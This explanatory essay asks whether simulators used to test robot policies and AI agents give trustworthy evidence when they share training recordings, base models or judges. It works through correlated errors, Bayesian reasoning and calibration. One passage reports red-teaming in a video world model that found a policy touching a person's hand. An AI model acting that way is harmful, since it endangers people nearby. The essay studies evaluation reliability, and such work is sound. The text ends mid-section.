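# Can simulated environments validate AI behavior when the simulators share calibration data?

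## How simulators for testing AI are built, and what they can have in common

A simulator is a program that stands in for the real surroundings of an AI system under test, such as the kitchen counter in front of a robot arm or the customer at the other end of a chat. Developers use simulators mainly because real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one robot policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions) for which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work. Before anyone relies on a simulator, someone has to validate it, which means showing that its results are accurate enough for a stated use. Building and validating a simulator both require real observations, which are scarce, so the builders of different simulators often use the same ones. A simulator's calibration data are the observations used to build, train or adjust it.

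Suppose a developer wants to know whether a robot policy can clear bottles off a table. She tests it in five world models, which are simulators trained on recordings to predict, as video, what follows each action. The policy passes in all five, but they all learned from the same recordings, none of which includes a bottle lying on its side. What can she conclude from the five passes about a table with a fallen bottle on it?

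The case is invented, but it resembles published results. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models after training each for a further 60,000 steps on the same expert recordings, with the same split between training and test data. Turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the reference environment, but five of the seven models showed no drop. How much the developer can conclude from passes in her simulators depends on how the simulators were built and what she wants to use the passes for.

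### Three kinds of simulator

A physics engine computes motion from equations. Given the position and velocity of everything in the scene and the robot's next command, it works out forces, contacts and friction, moves the scene forward by a fraction of a second, and repeats. The equations come from textbooks. Many of the numbers in them do not: how stiffly the arm's controller reacts, how much a joint rubs, how heavy the mug is. Builders estimate some of these by system identification. They record a real robot, replay its commands in the engine, and adjust the numbers until the simulated motion matches the recorded one. In the general form that *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) gives, the fitted parameters are

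$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \lVert f(s_t, a_t; \theta) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded runs, $s_t$ is the robot's recorded state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action it took, and $f$ is the engine's prediction of the next state under parameters $\theta$. The best parameters are those with the smallest total squared error, summed only over the recorded runs.

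The set of real recordings used to calibrate a simulator can be very small. *REALM* (2025), a benchmark of robot manipulation, has 14 free parameters for the friction and inertia of the simulated joints, and took their initial estimates from three recorded trajectories. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) fitted stiffness and damping to a small sample from two existing collections of demonstrations, RT-1 and BridgeData V2. It also used real photographs for the background and the surfaces of objects, so real data affect both what the policy's camera receives and how the arm moves. Sometimes the recordings lack a measurement needed for calibration. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) left the gripper out of the fitting because the data typically record it only as open or closed.

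World models replace the equations with a trained video generator. *GE-Sim 2.0* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method. Builders take a model that generates video from a text prompt and an image, replace the text with the robot's actions, and train the model further on robot videos paired with action logs. The training data varies a lot. Ma and colleagues assembled about 12,980 hours, of which 5,377 came from open robot datasets, 3,894 from their own robots, and the rest from internet and physics videos and from people filming their own hands. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, first trained a model on 44,711 hours of human video, then adapted it to each robot with a small dataset.

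A test in a world model starts from one real image of a scene. The policy picks an action, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy picks its next action from those frames, until the task ends or time runs out. Then a person or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) scores the video. Real data enter the test through the web video used to train the world model, the robot logs, the opening image, and, if a model does the scoring, that model's training data.

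Gao and colleagues point out that the robot logs consist mostly of expert demonstrations, in which an operator does the task well. Such logs contain few mistakes, and world models trained on them are often poor at predicting the results of actions that no operator took.

Simulators for AI agents don't need to model physics. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for airlines and shops, a language model plays the customer, following written instructions that give the customer's goal and constraints. The agent under test replies and calls tools that read or change a database. When the conversation ends, a script compares the database with the expected result and records a pass or a fail. In other tests, a language model also simulates the tools, for example by writing a booking system's response to a request, or grades the transcript.

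Real data enter here mostly through the text the language model was trained on. There is usually no step like the fitting of joint friction, in which someone would adjust the simulated customer until it matched recordings of the airline's actual customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 language models in the customer's role, only four of which had extra training for simulating users or writing like people. To compare the models with real people, they had to recruit 451 participants to play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks.

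### What simulators can share

Different simulators can share calibration data. Gao and colleagues list which robot datasets were used to train which world models, and a few datasets appear repeatedly. BridgeData V2, which has about 60,000 trajectories from 24 scenes, was used to train IRASim, UniSim and WorldGym, among others. Li and colleagues also fitted their physics engine to it and one other collection. So even simulators as different as a physics engine and a video generator may both depend on recordings of the same 24 scenes. The engine depends on them less, because it takes only a few controller settings from the data, while the generator learns from them how objects behave.

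Simulators can also share code or a base model. One of the seven world models that Zhang and colleagues tested is Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video model from the chip maker NVIDIA. DreamDojo is built on that model, and GE-Sim 2.0 is built on its predecessor. Cosmos-Predict2.5 compresses its video with a component from Wan, the model family that Ma and colleagues chose as the base for GigaWorld-1. At least five of the 31 simulated customers belong to OpenAI's GPT series. Simulators can also share a judge. If one vision-language model scores the videos from all five of the developer's simulators and mistakes a bottle near the bin for a bottle in the bin, that error will appear in the scores for all five.

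Shared modelling assumptions are harder to spot, because two teams can make the same one without sharing any files. For example, a policy usually needs the positions of the robot's joints as well as the camera image. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GE-Sim predicts those positions, while the other six systems calculate them from the policy's commands. Qiu and colleagues object that commands drift away from what the arm really does. If the arm jammed against the table, those six systems would still give the policy the position it had commanded. Qiu and colleagues also say that physics engines routinely make a simplification of their own, leaving out the slight give in the gears of a robot's joints.

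Simulators can also share the data used to check them. Two simulators might be built from separate recordings, code and assumptions, yet both be judged accurate on the same benchmark. If that benchmark omits a situation, neither simulator's score measures how it behaves in that situation.

The worst combination is a check that reuses the calibration data. Two physics engines could give identical, correct motion for every upright bottle but differ on fallen ones. In one, a fallen bottle rolls away when the gripper touches it, and in the other it stays put. At most one of them is right for a given bottle on a given table. If the calibration recordings contain no fallen bottles, both engines get exactly the same score on them. Fitting then gives no reason to prefer either engine, and neither does any other statistic from the same recordings.

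Holding back part of the recordings for testing is standard practice, but it helps only to a limited extent. If a collection contains no fallen bottles, a random tenth of it won't contain any either. Ma and colleagues use a stricter method, keeping whole episodes out of training, including their object layouts and starting positions. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training clips. But the test episodes still come from the same collection and cover the same eight families of tasks, so they also lack any condition that nobody recorded.

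The simulators could still be right about fallen bottles, even though their calibration data omit them. The laws of rolling hold whether or not anyone filmed a bottle rolling, and web video surely contains plenty of bottles on their sides. But evidence that a simulator is right about a condition missing from its calibration data has to come from something other than a good score on those data.

### Ranking, estimating, ruling out

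What counts as accurate enough depends on the use of the test, and three uses differ sharply in what they demand.

One is ranking policies by performance. A simulator can be wrong about every success rate and still put the policies in the right order, for instance if it makes every task somewhat too hard. Li and colleagues explicitly aim for relative performance to carry over to reality, not for an exact copy of it. They measure this with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric takes the largest real performance difference between it and any policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, then averages these values over all policies. Zero means that no pair is out of order, and swapping two nearly equal policies raises the value only slightly. Even a value of zero holds only for the policies compared. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World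 through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

Estimating a success rate requires more accuracy than ranking policies, because a constant bias no longer cancels out. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tested eight versions of a policy in a world model built on Google's video generator Veo. The ranking was accurate, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. These results would help someone choose a version to develop further, but not someone who needed to promise a customer a figure. Because the two kinds of error differ, *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), a paper on another world model, reports them separately, with rank violations for the ordering and percentage points for the rates.

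Ruling out a rare failure takes many trials. If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$, so excluding a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean trials. Running that many may be practical in a simulator, which is much of a simulator's appeal. But the calculation bounds only the failure rate in the simulator. If the failure arises only with fallen bottles, and fallen bottles in the simulator behave like upright ones, three million clean trials are no better evidence than 3,000 that the policy can handle real fallen bottles.

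A simulator can succeed at the other two uses and still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 real trials lowers the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, so a simulator that misses it entirely can still rank policies perfectly and estimate their success rates about as accurately as anyone could measure.

Finding a failure is much easier than excluding one. The Gemini Robotics Team also used their simulator for red-teaming, a deliberate search for bad behaviour. In one generated scene, the policy was told to grab a red block quickly and brought the gripper into contact with a person's hand. The team rebuilt such scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. Developers can check a simulated failure in a real trial, but a search that finds no failures leaves them nothing specific to confirm. The developer with the five passes has no failure to confirm.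 Her results may well help her choose between policies for upright bottles, but they give her very little basis for telling anyone that a fallen bottle is safe.

### Older experience, and three views

Climate and crop scientists have worked with overlapping models for decades. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), under the World Climate Research Programme, has modelling centres around the world run the same experiments, such as the climate of the recent past or a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and compares the results with one another and with observations. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count over 84 models from at least 43 institutes. Many of these models overlap. For example, the British and Norwegian models both use McICA, a scheme for computing how radiation passes through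 a cloudy atmosphere. Modellers also often tune and evaluate their models against the same observations. In the Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP), which began similar work for crops in 2011, research groups run their own models on the same sites, weather and farming practices, and compare outputs such as yield. Crop models also share similar equations for processes such as photosynthesis, and common field data for calibration.

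People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what a simulated test is worth. One view is that agreement between simulators with a common origin is weak evidence, because their errors tend to coincide, so five results may carry little more information than one. Another is that simulators are already good enough to compare AI systems and screen out the poor ones, since that requires a roughly correct ranking rather than an exact copy of the world. A third is that simulation can support claims about real performance if new real-world trials are used to measure and correct its error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) is an example of this third approach.

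## The view that agreement between such simulators is weak evidence

A sceptic can argue that the developer's five simulators tend to be wrong about the same things, even if none of them is bad. Climate scientists have long made this argument about ensembles, the sets of models they run on the same question and compare. *On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) starts from the extreme case of running one model 30 times, which gives the same answer 30 times whether the model is good or bad. Real ensembles are more varied, but *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) warns that because research groups borrow so much from one another, agreement within an ensemble "might not imply robustness".

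### Averaging does not remove a common error

Suppose $N$ simulators each estimate a policy's real success rate, $T$. Simulator $i$'s estimate is

$$x_i = T + c + e_i$$

Here $c$ is an error common to all the simulators, and $e_i$ is simulator $i$'s own error. Both are zero on average, and each $e_i$ is uncorrelated with $c$ and with the other simulators' own errors. Let each simulator's total error, $c + e_i$, have variance $s^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two simulators' total errors. Those total errors share only $c$, so $c$ has variance $rs^2$ and each $e_i$ has variance $(1-r)s^2$.

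Now average the $N$ estimates. Every one of them contains the same $c$, so averaging leaves it untouched. The own errors partly cancel, and their average has variance $(1-r)s^2/N$. Adding the two parts gives the error variance of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x} - T) = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

With independent simulators it would be $s^2/N$. The effective number of models is the number of independent simulators whose average would be as precise as this one. Setting $s^2/N_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the variance above gives

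$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/r$ but never exceeds it.

If 20 simulators have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is $10\sqrt{0.525}$, or 7.2 points. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would calculate $10/\sqrt{20}$, or 2.2 points, and would be far too confident. Averaging the 20 simulators reduces error only as much as averaging 1.9 independent ones would, and adding a thousand more of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.

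The correlation does not have to be that high to matter. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applied the same formula to ten language models that judged pairs of answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made the ten models worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

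Unanimity is therefore much less reassuring than it would be if the simulators' errors were independent. In the example with 20 simulators, suppose that the errors are normally distributed. With $r = 0.5$, the common error $c$ and each simulator's own error have the same distribution. All 20 estimates are too high exactly when $-c$ is smaller than all 20 of the simulators' own errors. This has a probability of 1/21, because each of the 21 values is equally likely to be the smallest. The estimates are all too low equally often, so all 20 simulators err on the same side 9.5% of the time. With independent errors, that would happen about once in 524,000 cases.

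Annan and Hargreaves caution against relying too heavily on the effective number of independent models. One estimate put it at eight for an older climate ensemble. Eight independent models would all err on the same side only once in 128 cases, so the true value of any quantity would almost certainly lie within their range. Annan and Hargreaves find that much confidence unrealistic, given the limitations all climate models share.

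An effective number is only as accurate as the value of $r$ used to calculate it, and nobody can determine $r$ from the simulators' results. The simulators' estimates scatter around their average only because of errors they don't share, so the scatter has variance $(1-r)s^2$. If the estimates from 20 simulators have a standard deviation of 2 points, that fits $r = 0.5$ and $s = 2.8$, in which case the average is typically wrong by about 2 points. It fits $r = 0.96$ and $s = 10$ equally well, and then the average is typically wrong by about 10 points.

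Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, faced this problem with 15 climate models' forecasts of British temperatures. They showed that the variance estimated from the spread has to be divided by $1-r$, which doubles it when the correlation $r$ is 0.5 and quadruples it when $r$ is 0.75. They tried several values, admitted that they had no real idea which was right, and suggested that even 0.99 was possible. The only way they saw to estimate $r$ was to compare the models' predictions with observations not used to tune them. The view that simulation needs fresh real trials starts from the same point.

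A common error $c$ cancels when a developer compares two policies, provided it is the same for both. *GroundedDream* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is. The paper ran successive versions of a policy in several world models and in a reference simulator. Two of the world models overestimated success throughout, most of all for the weaker versions, which made the gaps between versions look smaller than they were. The paper's explanation is that a world model trained mainly on successful demonstrations still tends to predict success when a policy departs from them.

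### What five passes are worth

The developer with the fallen bottle has passes and not estimated rates, so her problem calls for Bayes' theorem. Let $U$ stand for "the policy is unsafe with fallen bottles", and let $A$ and $B$ be passes in two simulators. Then

$$P(U \mid A, B) = \frac{P(A \mid B, U)\; P(B \mid U)\; P(U)}{P(A, B)}$$

Replacing $P(A \mid B, U)$ with $P(A \mid U)$ is correct only if $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $U$. This means that once the truth is known, one simulator's result gives no further information about the other's. People usually make the replacement because $P(A \mid U)$ is the quantity they have.

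Simulators can be conditionally independent and still agree often. As Abramowitz and colleagues remark, models should obviously depend on each other in one way, since all of them should approximate the same reality. Good simulators will mostly pass safe policies and fail unsafe ones, so they will mostly agree. But if a wrong pass in one simulator makes a wrong pass in another more likely among unsafe policies, the simulators are not conditionally independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence.

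Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Before any test, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that her policy is unsafe with fallen bottles. She also thinks there is a 40% chance, whether or not the policy is safe, that the shared recordings omit fallen bottles, in which case she assumes no simulator can flag the problem. If the recordings include them, each simulator flags an unsafe policy 90% of the time, independently of the others. A safe policy always passes.

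An unsafe policy passes all five simulators with probability

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.4$$

and the chance that the policy is unsafe after five passes is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 9.1\%$$

Suppose she instead treats the passes as independent. A single simulator passes an unsafe policy with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46$, so all five would pass it with probability $0.46^5 \approx 0.021$. The same formula then gives a risk of 0.5%, about 18 times too low.

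A pass in the first simulator cuts the risk by about half, to 10.3%. Passes in the other four together cut it by little more than one further percentage point. If the policy is unsafe, it has a 46% chance of passing in the first simulator. Given that pass, its chance of passing in the second is 88%, and given two passes, its chance of a third is almost 99%. Each pass makes it more likely that fallen bottles are missing from the recordings, in which case the next pass would be no evidence that the policy is safe.

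Adding more simulators trained on these recordings cannot bring the risk below 9.1%. A pass in one more simulator would reduce it to 4.4% if that simulator were trained on separate recordings with an independent 40% chance of omitting fallen bottles. It would be even better for her to check the recordings for fallen bottles. If she found none, the risk would return to 20%, regardless of the simulator results.

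The result depends heavily on the 40% chance of omission, so a critic of the sceptical view should challenge that figure. With a 5% chance, the risk after many passes would settle at 1.2%, which may be acceptable for clearing bottles. Sceptics have no general argument that the chance is high, and can say only that more passes do not reduce it.

Safety engineers know this as common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, considers two protective barriers. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that each fails on its own when needed, and $q_{cc}$ the chance that a single cause defeats both. The chance that both fail is then

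$$q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\, q_1 q_2$$

If two barriers each fail once in 100 demands, independent failures defeat both once in 10,000. A common cause that defeats both once in 1,000 demands makes the combined failure rate about 11 times as high. The same formula applies to the developer's five simulators, with 0.4 as the probability of the common cause.

Keeping the simulators' builders apart would not fully solve the problem. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently, contrary to what software engineers had hoped. The theory offered to explain this was that some inputs are hard for everybody, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a worse case, in software that processed a catalogue of satellites. Two supposedly separate checks imported the same table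 of constants, so they could not disagree about what a status code meant, and errors in the table passed both. The errors were found only in a second review, which consulted the catalogue's own page of definitions.

Some correlations are less damaging than a shared blind spot, a condition that several simulators misrepresent in the same way. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) models a developer who releases an AI model only if it passes every test in a set, with one shared factor behind all the tests' errors. In this setup, each extra required pass makes a clearance more trustworthy, and enough passes can bring it to any level of reliability short of certainty, but the tests also reject more and more good models. Each additional test still has some power to separate good models from bad ones that have passed all the earlier tests, whereas a simulator that cannot represent the danger has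 no such power. A developer therefore needs to know which of these situations she is in before she takes reassurance from a larger set of tests.

### How much the data can reveal

The limit of 9.1% came from an assumption about one omitted condition. A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives a more general limit. It uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much learning $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$. Let $X$ be the way things really behave, $D$ the recordings, and $Z$ everything that all five simulators produce. If the simulators know nothing about $X$ except what they got from $D$, then

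$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

Results computed only from a dataset cannot contain more information about the world than the dataset does. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives a short proof, which counts in two ways the information that the recordings $D$ and the results $Z$ jointly carry about $X$. If we count the recordings first, the total is $I(X;D)$, because the results add nothing to them. If we count the results first, the total is $I(X;Z)$ plus whatever the recordings add, which cannot be less than zero. The two totals must be equal, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot be larger than $I(X;D)$.

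Since $Z$ covers all the simulators at once, adding more of them does not raise the limit. Randomness does not raise it either. A world model may generate a different video on every run, but the random numbers that produce the variation carry no information about real bottles.

Statisticians have a parallel result for Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity from data. In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) proved that samples generated only from a dataset add no Fisher information to it. They compare this with the bootstrap, which resamples a dataset to measure how much an estimate varies. Drawing more bootstrap samples does not make the original estimate more precise.

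The inequality limits what the data contain, but the usual analysis need not extract all of it. A generative model can extract more, probably helped by assumptions built into its design. In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) trained generative models on short stretches of a computationally demanding molecular simulation, then used the generated data to estimate the simulation's statistics. Training on 0.1 nanoseconds gave estimates about as accurate as 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of direct simulation. The error fell at first as they generated more data, then levelled off or rose.

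Everything here rests on the condition that the simulators bring in no outside knowledge, and few real simulators meet it. A physics engine contains laws of motion that physicists established long before anyone filmed this robot. Most world models start from a video generator that has learned from a great deal of web video. If $S$ is such an outside source, the limit rises to

$$I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

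The second term is the information about the world that the source provides and the recordings do not, and it can be large. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) warns that many influential studies of generated training data used generators pre-trained on big external datasets, and so credited the generated data with knowledge that came from the pre-training.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also object, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, that the inequality ignores the work of computing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength given the rules of its games but no human data. The rules already determined which moves were best, so in information-theoretic terms the program learned almost nothing, but no person could have found those moves just by reading the rules. In the same way, an engine with the right laws can show how a bottle would roll through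 a crowded scene, which nobody could work out by hand.

These are good objections to the claim that simulators can never reveal anything new, but they do less to show that agreement is strong evidence. An engine computes the consequences of whatever rules it contains, including any wrong ones. Simulators can also share outside knowledge, just as they share the recordings. The engines use the same textbook mechanics, and several world models are derived from the same few video generators. Such knowledge may well make each simulator more accurate, so that $s$ falls. But if it mostly removes errors that differed between simulators, $r$ rises, and agreement becomes a worse guide to their accuracy.

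### Fitting a wrong model

Even correct laws help only as far as an engine applies them correctly, and every engine simplifies. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way of including the simplification in the calibration. In its plainest form, a real observation $z_i$ made under conditions $x_i$ is

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

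where $\eta$ is the simulator, $\theta$ its parameters and $\varepsilon_i$ the measurement noise. The remaining term, $\delta$, is the model discrepancy: the gap between the simulator and reality that remains even at the best parameter values. Ordinary least-squares fitting leaves $\delta$ out. As *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains, the fit then forces the parameters to make up for a wrong structure, and the estimates often come out biased.

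In a toy example that Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied in 2014, a machine turns effort $x$ into work. The simulator assumes no losses, so it computes work as $\beta x$. The real machine has friction and produces $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$, so the true efficiency at low effort is $\beta = 0.65$. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) lists the results of fitting the frictionless simulator to noisy measurements, with standard deviations in brackets.

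| Measurements | Fitted $\beta$, effort 0.1 to 4 | Fitted $\beta$, effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |

More data reduces the estimate's uncertainty without making it more accurate. With 11 measurements at low effort, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate, and with 91 it is more than six away. The fitted line still looks fine where there are data, because at an effort of 4 it is only about 5% too high, which is easy to miss among noisy measurements. At an effort of 20, it predicts 11.4 units of work, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, but the real machine produces 6.5.

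Suppose five teams each take their own 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, and each fit the frictionless simulator. Although they share no data, all five will get a value near 0.57, agree closely about an effort of 20, and be badly wrong about it, because they share an assumption and a range of conditions. Held-back measurements from the same range would hardly expose the error. A team that had measured between 2 and 6 would get 0.53. Noise would be unlikely to explain that difference, so the mismatch would suggest that the straight line was wrong.

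Including $\delta$ helps mostly within the range of the data. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown smooth curve and estimate it along with the parameters. O'Hagan reports that in the machine example, predictions within the measured range became accurate and improved with more data, but more data did not help beyond that range. For any value of $\beta$, some curve $\delta$ makes the sum match reality perfectly, so measurements can determine the sum without determining how much of it comes from $\beta$ and how much from $\delta$. A prediction for an effort of 20 depends on that division. O'Hagan's remedy is to add knowledge about the machine, for example that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more and more as effort rises. He calls getting such knowledge for conditions outside the data "seriously challenging".

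Extrapolating beyond the calibration data is sometimes possible. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) predicted how mirrors for chip-making machines respond to temperatures far above those in their calibration data, and did much better than existing methods. Their method restricts the discrepancy between the simulator and reality. Among other things, the user has to fix the discrepancy's average over chosen parts of the data range in advance, with zero as the default. If that assumption is wrong, it no longer supports the extrapolation.

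A robot policy can easily take a simulator outside its data, because the policy need not behave like the operator in the recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) audited a simulator that another team had released for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The policies that failed had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as that team's own policy does, into a region where a good score on recorded commands does not indicate accuracy. The audit also includes simulators trained on a recording in which the robot never falls. They almost never predicted a fall, so their agreement that a robot will stay on its feet is poor evidence that it will.

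## The view that simulators are good enough to compare and screen AI systems

People who build simulators for evaluation can accept much of the sceptic's argument and still find their simulators useful. They usually want to know which of several policies to keep working on. Their realistic alternative is a handful of trials on a busy robot, and those trials also have errors.

Ma and colleagues cite real trials that took 2.4 minutes of human work each. Suppose a developer saves 40 versions of a policy during training. Testing each one 20 times on the robot would take 32 hours. If she runs all 40 in a simulator and tests only the top five on the robot, the robot work takes 4 hours. She may discard the best version this way, but that matters little if one of the five is nearly as good, and she still tests the versions she keeps in real trials.

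Simulated trials are easier to run in large numbers than physical ones. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) put eight policies through 4,186 simulated trials in about 100 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor. Simulated trials are also easier to repeat. A physical robot and its surroundings never restart from exactly the same state, so one policy may have to handle an awkwardly folded towel that another doesn't. In a world model, every policy can start from the same image. World models also need less preparation than physics engines. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, experts can take months to make an engine's images look enough like a real camera's.

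### When errors cancel

If a simulator is wrong by the same amount about two policies, the error cancels out when they are compared. For example, if policy A is actually 10 percentage points better than policy B, the simulator will still show a 10-point difference.

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 55% | 58% |
| Policy B | 60% | 45% | 62% |
| A's lead, in points | 10 | 10 | −4 |

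Simulator 1 makes every task too hard and takes 15 points off both policies, so A keeps its lead. Simulator 2 takes 12 points off A and adds 2 to B, perhaps because B often narrowly misses its grasp and the simulator shows the object rising with the gripper anyway. Simulator 2 wrongly ranks B above A, even though its average error is 7 points, less than half that of simulator 1.

More generally, let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be one simulator's errors for the two policies. Suppose that both are zero on average and have variance $v$, and that the correlation between them is $\rho$. The error in the estimated difference then has variance

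$$\operatorname{Var}(c_A - c_B) = 2v(1-\rho)$$

The comparison is exact when $\rho = 1$, however large $v$ is, but when $\rho = 0$ the estimated difference is less accurate than either success rate alone. The difference is more accurate than a single success rate only when $\rho$ is above one half. That seems likely for two versions of one policy that move and fail in much the same way, but it is less obvious for policies from different laboratories.

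Published results clearly show that a simulator's errors can depend on the policy being tested. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested world models on eight policies with success rates between 29.3% and 85.0%, as measured in LIBERO, an established robot simulator, rather than on a real robot. The three best policies had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in LIBERO, but one world model, adapted from the video generator Wan, gave them 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, placing the best policy last of the three. With 300 runs per policy, chance could explain the exact order, but the best policy's six-point lead over the third best had disappeared. The paper's own world model ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points, so such errors are not inevitable.

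In *DreamTrue* (2026), by contrast, a baseline world model overestimated weak policies most, because it tended to turn failed grasps into successes. The line fitted to its predictions puts a policy with a 10% success rate at about 18%, and one with a 90% rate at about 91%. The reference success rates again came from a simulator. Both kinds of error make the gap between good and bad policies look smaller, as the overestimates in *GroundedDream* did.

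Even a world model's speed setting can change how robot policies rank. Many video generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, and fewer steps make them faster. When *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) cut the number of steps to two, the policy Octo scored higher than the policy OpenVLA in some of its world models, although OpenVLA did better on a real robot. World models trained in a different way kept the correct order with two steps.

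### Comparisons with real robots

So whether errors cancel well enough has to be tested, and the builders' best evidence comes from running the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, did this with 18 policies. They trained two types of policy on demonstrations that varied in number and quality, so the policies had a wide range of success rates and failed in many ways. They ran each policy 20 times on the robot and 50 times in the simulator. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.88, where 1 would mean the points lay exactly on a rising line. That figure probably understates somewhat how well the simulator tracks real performance. With 20 real runs, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would have had a correlation below 1.

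The world model in that study began as Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The team trained it on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and then on 30 hours of what they call play. During play, a vision-language model proposed a task based on what was on the table, a policy attempted it, and cameras recorded the result, including slips, collisions and missed grasps. The test tasks used the same three sets of objects as the play: a bowl with a carrot and a toy bear, a pair of blocks, and a towel. The world model had therefore been trained on the objects in the test, though not on the policies being tested. For unfamiliar objects, Yin and colleagues checked how closely the generated video resembled the real video, but not whether the success rates agreed.

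Jeon and colleagues adapted a version of Wan using DROID, then tested it further from its training data, on scenes from RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots built to the DROID design. The robot and cameras were familiar, but the scenes and tasks came from a separate collection. Each simulated trial started from the opening images of a real one, and GPT-4o scored the resulting video from 0 to 5, with credit for partial progress. Across the eight policies, these scores correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The correlation fell to 0.901 when only plain successes counted, and it was 0.876 with a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simulated ranking thus depends on how the videos are scored as well as on the simulated physics.

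The researchers also used an image editor to move the robot into eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. The resulting scores had a 0.970 correlation with the leaderboard, and the paper concludes that the method could help evaluate policies before anyone deploys them in such places. But the leaderboard scores come from ordinary rooms, and nobody ran the policies in a real mine. The correlation would have been just as high if the new backdrops made no difference in the simulator, even if a real mine would affect how the policies perform.

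A similar figure, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six RoboArena policies over 90 sessions each. Its test was easier in one respect, because the world model received each policy's sequence of actions at the start and the policies never had to react to generated images. In the tests by Yin and by Jeon and their colleagues, a small error in one generated frame could lead the policy to choose a different action, and the error could then grow.

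The evaluation by the Gemini Robotics Team is the most informative about unfamiliar conditions. The team adapted Veo using a large set of robot recordings. They compared eight policy versions on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five familiar tasks, then tested five of the versions under conditions outside their training. For these tests, they used an image editor to add a coloured cloth to the table, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an object the policies had never handled, such as a teacup or a toy jeep. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props and ran the policies on a real robot.

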